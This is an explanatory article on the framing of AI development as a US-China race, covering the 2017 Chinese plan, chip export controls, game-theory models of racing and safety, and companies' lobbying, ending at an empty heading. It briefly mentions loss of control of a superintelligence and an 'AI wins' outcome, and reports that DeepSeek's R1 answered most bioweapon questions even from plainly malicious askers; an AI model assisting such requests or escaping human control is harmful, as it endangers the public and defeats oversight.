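# Chinese AI companies, state backing and the argument that the United States must win an AI race

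## Where the idea of an AI race with China came from

Since 2017 many American officials, executives and investors have described the development of artificial intelligence as a race that either the United States or China will win. This framing supports a common argument that American companies must build AI fast and under light regulation, because otherwise Chinese companies will take the lead with the help of state backing (money, computing power, tax relief, contracts or protection from their government). The Biden administration and the second Trump administration both adopted the framing, but they disagreed about what winning would mean and therefore about what to do.

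A few companies come up often in this debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public in late 2022. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google develops the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also builds its own models. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry depends on.

On the Chinese side, DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company from the same city, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

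Some of these companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. To train and run them, the companies need compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. American firms design most of the best chips, so the US government can restrict access to them through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. Export controls work less well on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, because no government can recall the parameters after they are published.

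### The 2017 plan and its American readers

Most accounts of the race begin with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The plan had three steps, quoted here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Chinese AI would be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020. Some Chinese technologies and applications would lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

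China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan already called AI "a new focus of international competition" and sought a "first-mover advantage" for China. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. The plan gave companies the main say over which technologies to pursue and left planning, policy support and regulation to the government.

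The translators disagreed about how alarming the plan was in their joint commentary, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a wish list for Santa, with little explanation of how to fulfil the wishes other than by spending money. Creemers thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a ploy for world domination, since the drafters were mainly concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, but still expected considerable resources to follow. Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that officials would lead the effort, because private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. A few months later, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) added in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese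 technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

Discussion of the plan in Washington lost most of this ambivalence. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who then chaired an advisory board to the Pentagon, summarised the plan for a defence audience. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address* (2017), he said that the Chinese would overtake the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" five years later. His summary was much stronger than the plan's text, which for 2025 promised a world-leading level only in *some* technologies and applications. Schmidt's own forecast was milder. He said China would possibly be level with the United States in five years. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked Americans into founding NASA, and asked for more research funding and easier immigration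 for scientists, but not for lighter regulation.

The US government named China a "strategic competitor" in its 2017 National Security Strategy, and by 2018 journalists were writing of an "AI cold war". He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, trace the phrase to a *Wired* article from October 2018. They distinguish it from talk of competition, because speaking of a cold war or an arms race presents the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. Critics in their literature review point out that during the actual Cold War, US officials made policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. That precedent is a reason to check claims about Chinese AI, but it doesn't establish whether they are true.

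### The commission and the chip controls

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) reported that the commission's 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the people advising the government to spend more on AI therefore worked for companies that sold it. The commission approved its 750-page final report on 1 March 2021.

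Later that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned two House committees in *Joint Written Testimony* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They mainly proposed public spending, and asked Congress to raise non-defence funding for AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They also wanted armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, joint export controls with allies on chipmaking equipment, and a lead of at least two generations over China in chips. According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, the commissioners argued in their report that the United States could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

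After the commission closed, Schmidt and its former director founded a private successor with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project, in October 2021, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In the institute's view, this was how the AI race went from an occasional talking point to an institution.

On 16 September 2022, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told Schmidt's new organisation that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and described a competitor willing to put "nearly limitless resources" into overtaking American technology (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

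The controls followed on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets them out. Sellers now needed a licence to export certain high-performance chips to China, or goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. They also needed one to export equipment to factories in China that made advanced chips (for logic chips, those at 16 or 14 nanometres and below), and applications to supply Chinese-owned factories were likely to be refused. Americans needed permission to help factories in China make these chips. Officials tied the rules to Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead at a briefing the following week, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

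In public, the government justified the controls by pointing to weapons, military planning and surveillance, and one official cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. A 2026 history, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, adds another motive: worry about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its evidence is mostly biographical, in that several of the officials behind the controls had come from research circles where people took AGI seriously. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of those circles. The officials' backgrounds are weaker evidence of motive than a stated reason would be, but they are still some evidence.

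OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the chip controls, and the motive for the controls became easier to see. Transformer describes three ideas that then spread among officials: AGI might be close, it might arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. Anyone who accepts all three will see chip controls as a way to decide who wins, rather than as one trade measure among many.

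### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was very cheap, and within a week DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. Economy Middle East reported that Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent on 27 January, cutting its market value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors had assumed that only a few very rich American companies could compete at this level.

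The political reaction to R1 came as quickly as the market's. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the head of a technology trade group told reporters that the top concern now had to be making sure the United States wins, according to eNCA's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts Silicon Valley*. Trump called it a "wake-up call", but he also said, in a less often quoted part of his reaction, that a cheaper way of building AI was "a positive" and that Americans might copy it instead of spending billions, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

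David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, drew a lesson about regulation from R1. He said it showed that Trump "was right to rescind" a Biden order that he said had hamstrung American companies. But Trump had revoked that order on the day R1 came out, so the Chinese model can't have been the reason for his decision.

### What "winning" has meant

All these people talk about a race. Ask what the prize is, though, and there are at least four answers.

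In one version of the race, the goal is to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay quoted in Transformer that "the free world's very survival is at stake". On this view, a lead of a few months could matter more than anything else because it becomes permanent.

The idea of a race also has a military side. In March 2021 Schmidt and colleagues warned that the "competitive military-technical advantage" of the US armed forces "could be lost within the next decade" unless they adopted AI faster. Having the best model may matter little for this advantage. An expert in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, a three-month lead can vanish if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

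Winning can also mean selling the AI technology that the world uses. "The metric is market share", the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in September 2025, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Sacks gave the figure of 80 percent in five years on two occasions, but for different measures. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports it as a share of the world's compute, while the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reports it as American companies' share of the AI market.

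The last answer is diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy. In May 2026, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *The Tech High Ground* that a country gains little from inventing things first unless they also come to "be adopted across the economy and national security enterprise", and recalled that the Soviet Union had failed at this. Chinese policymakers also talk mostly about diffusion, as Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

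Some speakers have changed how they describe the race. In 2022 Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in chips. By 2026 he was calling the idea of a finish line "misleading and counterproductive", though he still defended the chip controls. Sacks spoke of market share in 2025, but at Davos in January 2026 he warned about American pessimism and the number of state laws. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I worry that we could lose the AI race".

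Evidence about one contest is often poor evidence about another. If cheap Chinese open-weight models took over much of the world market while American laboratories stayed a year ahead at the frontier, the United States would be losing by Krishnan's measure but winning by Aschenbrenner's. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* similarly describes a narrow American lead in the race to AGI and a much less secure position elsewhere. There is still a fair case for treating the contests as one race, because the prizes are connected. Sullivan argues that a lead in AI would speed up progress in nearly every other field of science and military power.

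### One framing, two policies

Two administrations both wanted to beat China but adopted very different policies, largely because they had different ideas of what the prize was. If the prize is AGI, or a military advantage that depends on compute, it makes sense to keep chips away from China. Biden's officials did that in 2022, and in January 2025 they extended the approach by limiting how many advanced chips most other countries could buy.

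If the goal is market share, limits on sales to the rest of the world are self-defeating. On 8 May 2025 Sacks posted, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go" ("diffusion" refers to the spread of chips between countries). The administration scrapped the rule, as CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) recounts. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then made worldwide adoption of American technology an official goal. Krishnan rejected the older goal of AGI and dismissed the idea that it was imminent as "a distraction".

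Trump's officials tightened the limits on Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025, but in December Trump agreed to let the company sell its more powerful H200 chip there in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. Sacks argues for selling because he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to build its own. Sullivan answers that Beijing had already made domestic chips a top priority, and spent heavily on them with public money, before Washington drew up the controls.

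## The argument for speed, step by step

Sacks and Sullivan disagree about selling chips to China, but both think the United States has to stay ahead of it. People who also want AI built quickly and with few rules need a longer argument. In full, it has five premises:

1. China is trying to reach the most powerful AI before anyone else.
2. The Chinese state backs that effort.
3. China is close behind.
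4. A Chinese victory would be a disaster.
5. Restraint in the West would slow the West and not China.

Therefore the West must go fast.

Few people state the whole argument, but American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that Robert O'Brien co-founded after serving as national security adviser in Trump's first term, comes close. Its May 2026 paper describes a Chinese Communist Party that is "racing to dominate in AI", directs private companies "from the top down" and is "quickly closing the gap". The paper proposes low regulation, among other measures, on the grounds that heavy rules would let China take the lead. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the argument's last premise on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

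*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people usually debate whether to race and give the other claims little attention. It helps to examine each claim separately because they need different evidence and the conclusion depends far more on some than on others.

### What would count as evidence

The first premise concerns China's aims. Documents that set superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) as a national goal would support it, as would a state project that gathered the country's best chips in one place. A government that focused on getting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals would count against it. The argument can still hold without this premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay is the best-known case for racing, did not think Beijing had started, and wrote about what would happen "if and when"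 it woke up to AGI. But a race that may begin later is a weaker reason to hurry now, especially if American haste might start it.

The conclusion that the United States must win hardly depends on the premise that the Chinese state backs its AI companies. Testing that premise would mean finding out how much public money and compute reaches the companies that build frontier models, and whether they would fall behind without it. Even if they wouldn't, a Chinese company that built superintelligence with private money would still frighten the people who make this argument, because its government could take the system over. State backing matters mostly as a reason to expect Chinese companies to keep going through losses that would make American investors give up.

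The argument for speed depends on whether a given rule would delay American developers by longer than their lead over China. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official now at Anthropic, put that lead at six to nine months in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute, worth a lead of one to two years. On either estimate, a safety test that delayed American developers by a month would not lose them the race, but a two-year pause might. *America First*, an essay on the 2026 proposals to slow down, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it would need a deal with China only if China might otherwise overtake it.

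Restraint is said to slow the West without slowing China. Its effect on the West depends on the rule. A ban on large training runs would slow companies a lot, but a duty to publish test results would have little effect. Its effect on China depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies did not practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If Chhabra is right, slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to learn from, so Western restraint would slow China at least somewhat. Complaints about distillation are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that restraint would not slow China.

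The conclusion depends on both this premise and the one about disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, show why with an example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. Building is then the rational choice. If an agreement cut the 20 percent to 5, the same reasoning would favour restraint. If the chance stayed at 20 percent but China would keep control of its system, and Washington thought a Chinese victory only half as bad as losing control, the two options would be equally bad.

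The argument also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that the West could control what it built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies this belief as the difference between people who fear that a rival will dominate the world and people who fear human extinction. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a case against building superintelligence, describes one possible result of the race as "AI wins".

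Someone could accept all of the argument so far and still not conclude that regulation should be light. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories secured against spies and wanted them to use some of their lead to work on safety, both of which take money and time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposes making the United States better able to withstand hostile uses of AI, whoever builds it first, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

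### Why losing might be a disaster

Aschenbrenner published his essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He was an investor in AI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial interest in the argument as well as a belief in it.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, which Aschenbrenner treats as a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

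He argues that superintelligence could open a gap like that very quickly. Billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI systems took over AI research and each advance sped up the next, a lead of a few months might be enough. He also argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had.

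Such a lead would be the decisive strategic advantage that officials began to talk about after ChatGPT came out. Losing to a rival with that advantage would be worse than an ordinary defeat because it might be permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who could refuse orders or turn on them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove that check, so a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power for good. He admits he does not know what Beijing intends and argues instead from its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the end of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats against Taiwan.

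Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a shorter version of the case in 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. American Global Strategies worries about a milder disaster, in which Beijing controls the world's networks and technical standards. That would hurt the United States, but because a country can win back a market, it is a much weaker reason for taking large risks than the threat of a permanent dictatorship.

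Critics dispute the military half of this argument. Katzke and Futerman point out that it depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved military power gradually, rivals would see what was coming and could catch up or interfere. The leap would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, and the Gulf War is weak evidence that it could, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that democracies can't simply stop, but asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones need minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines as well as a good model.

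In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), who studies security at Georgia Tech, disputes the idea that cleverness wins wars. He argues that machines can help armies observe and act but can't supply the judgment about goals and values that guides a war. The 1991 coalition, for example, crushed Iraq's army, but Saddam Hussein ruled for another twelve years. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI near zero, which looks like the weakest part of his case, but his point about war doesn't depend on it.

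None of this shows that a decisive strategic advantage is impossible. Someone who gives it a 5 percent chance may still think it very important to keep China from gaining one. Katzke and Futerman's main objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the premise is true. If superintelligence would really let one country disarm all others, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. If progress was fast enough to leave every rival behind, it would also be too fast for research on controlling the system to keep up. And a system that could defeat any foreign army would give the few Americans who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens.

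Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous" and that a tight race would leave no margin for safety. His answer is for the United States to build a lead of about two years, so that it could use part of that time on safety before offering China a deal. A small mathematical model can help test whether a longer lead makes a race safer.

### A model of a race between two teams

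Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built that model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, the result is a disaster for everyone.

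A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams. At enmity 0, it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows exactly where the other stands. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, its safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. The team behind can win only by cutting its own safety level below *s* − *d*. Its project would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the team behind values that success at 1 − *e*, which makes staying behind worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

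*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e* (lead divided by enmity) without giving its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake. Safety can't go above 1, so the leader's level is min(1, *d*/*e*), as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. At that level the team behind gets 0.05 whether it overtakes (0.25 − 0.2) or stays put (0.25 × 0.2), so it has no reason to overtake. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5 and lowers the chance of disaster to 50 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.4 instead has the same effect. The race would be completely safe with a lead of 0.8 at the original enmity, or with an enmity of 0.2 at the original lead.

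People who want a larger American lead and people who want less hostility can therefore both cite this model. Amodei argued for a larger lead on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that if the two countries were neck and neck there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. They think people can do little about how much capability counts compared with risk-taking, because that depends largely on the technology.

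Neither group can use the model to show that going faster is safe in itself. A lead helps only because the leader uses it to take precautions, and what matters is the lead over the second-best team, whoever that is. If two American companies are level, their lead over China gives neither any room to be careful, unless they mind losing to each other much less than they mind losing to China.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information can, surprisingly, make disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, even its own. The chance rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have a reason to take risks. With five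 teams instead of two, the chance of disaster when no team knows any capability rises from zero to 60 percent.

The information in this model is about how capable a rival is. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping a promise supply a different kind of information, and the model doesn't include promises. Its result is therefore not an argument against letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's laboratories for that purpose.

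It leaves out much else, including the possibility of stealing an AI model, bombing a data centre or stopping development altogether. More important for this debate, it treats lead and enmity as independent of each other. If Washington widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.25 by means that raise enmity from 0.8 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.25.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes two of these features by letting each side pause and letting a disaster be worse than any defeat. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers.

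Suppose the winner takes everything, the leader is 0.2 ahead, luck plays a fairly small part, and both sides think a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good. By the paper's formulas, the side that is behind then does best to race, and the leader does best to pause even so. The leader would still have a 62 percent chance of getting there first, and it would avoid adding a risk of its own. So even if Bessent is right that the Chinese won't pause, the United States might still be able to, depending on how long its lead is and how bad a disaster would be.

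### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many people who say that nobody can stop the race have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each prefers the stag as long as the other turns up. If the race were a stag hunt, each side would want to hold back if the other did, and to race only if the other raced.

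*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a RAND model that can produce either game. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it has a three-in-four chance. If either races, the danger this creates lowers the payoff for both.

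When that cost is 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Cost of danger: 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States gets more by racing whether China holds back (7 instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 3). The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 5, when each could have had 6 if both had held back.

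Now raise the cost of danger to 3.

| Cost of danger: 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too (6 instead of 5). Neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. The better choice changes when the danger lowers the payoff from racing by 2, which is how much a country gains in these tables by being the only one to race, before counting the danger.

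The two games call for different kinds of agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break its promise, so a treaty needs penalties harsh enough to change the payoffs. A treaty in a stag hunt only has to make each side confident enough that the other is keeping its word. In the tables, when the danger is scored at 3, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above two thirds. When it is scored at 10, a one-in-five chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, and they conclude that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

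Aschenbrenner disagrees and calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", since a country that secretly broke one could gain a permanent advantage in months. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails, because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concludes that racing is the better choice unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A reply on LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a country whose rival holds back gains by building only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times the harm of doom. Ash's 50 percent is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, then once its probability passes 10 percent the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a country does better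 to hold back as long as its rival does. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

In a stag hunt, a country does best to hold back if its rival does, however bad losing would be. But the worse it would be to lose to China, the surer the United States must be that China really is holding back, so Aschenbrenner's worry about secret projects still largely applies.

Real countries also make more than one decision. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which ordinary AI progress brings some benefit each round until AGI arrives. Restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats faces a rival that races from then on. This works only if AGI seems far enough away and countries gain more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual racing. The second condition may be hard to meet because companies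 earn large sums from each new model.

RAND's tables also assume that both governments rate the danger equally. Suppose Washington rates it at 3 and Beijing rates it at 1. Beijing will then race regardless of what Washington does, and Washington will race too, even though it would have preferred to hold back.

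## What American companies ask for in China's name

Much of what American officials hear about Chinese AI comes from companies that want something from them. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told the publication Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Since 2017 companies have cited China when asking for research money, military contracts, relief from state laws, free use of copyrighted books, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales.

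### Early pitches

In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. Transformer, which takes the story from the *New Yorker*, reports that one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That conclusion carries some weight because intelligence officials were among the few people who could check such a claim.

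Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, mostly wanted the government to leave his company alone. He testified to the Senate in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Facebook was then using facial recognition to suggest names for people in users' photos. Chinese companies may well have faced fewer limits, but that doesn't mean stricter limits would have left Americans worse off.

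Defence suppliers asked for spending. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That is hard to believe if he meant total investment, since Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, while Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion. At best, his figure was true of a narrower measure, such as government spending. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI".

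The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, so the timing doesn't prove that the warnings led to the spending. But Wang clearly thought the warnings were worth paying to publicise. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

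*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries and that several senators then took up the theme. China came up both as the rival that would benefit if America regulated too much and as an example of too much regulation, as when one speaker cautioned "against adopting regulations that China has put in place". Both can be true, since a government can be strict about what chatbots say and lax about other things. But if Chinese companies keep up despite heavy rules, such rules can't be as crippling as the first argument implies.

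### The requests of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for what became Trump's AI Action Plan. The companies' answers are the best record of what they wanted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that criticizes framing AI as a race, cites them to show how thoroughly the industry had adopted the language of national security.

OpenAI (2025) sent fifteen pages, seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but gave no figure for the subsidies. As evidence of control, it cited Chinese law, under which the authorities could demand users' data, and the possibility that the Communist Party would compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. Those are real reasons not to run a power grid on DeepSeek's software, but they don't show that the state was running the company. OpenAI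 was calmer about R1 itself, judging its reasoning "at best on par with several US models".

OpenAI then listed four strategic advantages that it said China had. The first two were its power to gather resources quickly and its Belt and Road programme of infrastructure lending abroad. The other two were American state laws on AI and the copyright rules of democratic countries. OpenAI wanted these laws changed at home or blocked abroad.

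On state laws, OpenAI pointed to 781 AI-related bills introduced that year, though most such bills never become law. It proposed protecting companies that volunteered to work with the federal government from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. In return, the government could test their models. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the leading companies had already volunteered for this under Biden, and that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

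OpenAI made its boldest claim about copyright. It said that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost the protection of fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, then "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, and OpenAI asked the government to consider weighing in on such cases. Without fair use, American companies could still have bought licences to books and newspapers, though the expense might have been serious, especially for small companies, and some works would have been unavailable. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much worse its models would have become, and the claim that America would lose can't be judged without one.

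For data centres it wanted tax credits, loans, government guarantees to buy computing capacity, faster permits, and waivers from environmental review on national security grounds. Otherwise, it warned, investors' money would "flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP". It also wanted the government to pay for custom military models and friendly countries to ban Chinese models that "violate user privacy", which Meyer says many read as a criticism of DeepSeek. When American companies complain about Chinese state backing, they usually mean tax relief, loans, contracts and protection from foreign competitors.

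Anthropic (2025) drew a different lesson from the same Chinese model, R1. In the company's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test powerful models, foreign or American, and that if the evidence showed critical risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them.

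The four companies' main requests were these:

| Company | What it said about China | What it asked for | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state laws, fair use, help with data centres, no caps on chips for friendly countries | Less legal risk, cheaper construction, public contracts, foreign customers |
| Anthropic | China is advancing its efforts to build "powerful dual-use AI systems" | Tighter chip controls, government testing, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, AI throughout the federal government | Weaker Chinese rivals, cheaper power, public contracts |
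| Google | Policy will shape "the current global AI competition" | One national framework instead of state laws, no liability when others misuse its models, a lighter burden on cloud providers | Less legal risk, foreign cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Limits on chip exports to other countries are a "gift" to Chinese AI | Fewer countries under limits, stricter enforcement against untrusted data centres | Foreign cloud customers, fewer small competitors |

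Their sharpest disagreement was over Biden's diffusion rule, which let fewer than twenty countries import American AI chips without a cap and limited most others. Google thought the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, as Meyer reports. Microsoft had pledged more than $35 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure in 14 countries in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025). Microsoft argued that countries under a cap would turn to China. Anthropic thought the rule was too loose. Buyers in capped countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered because smugglers could exploit it.

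### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

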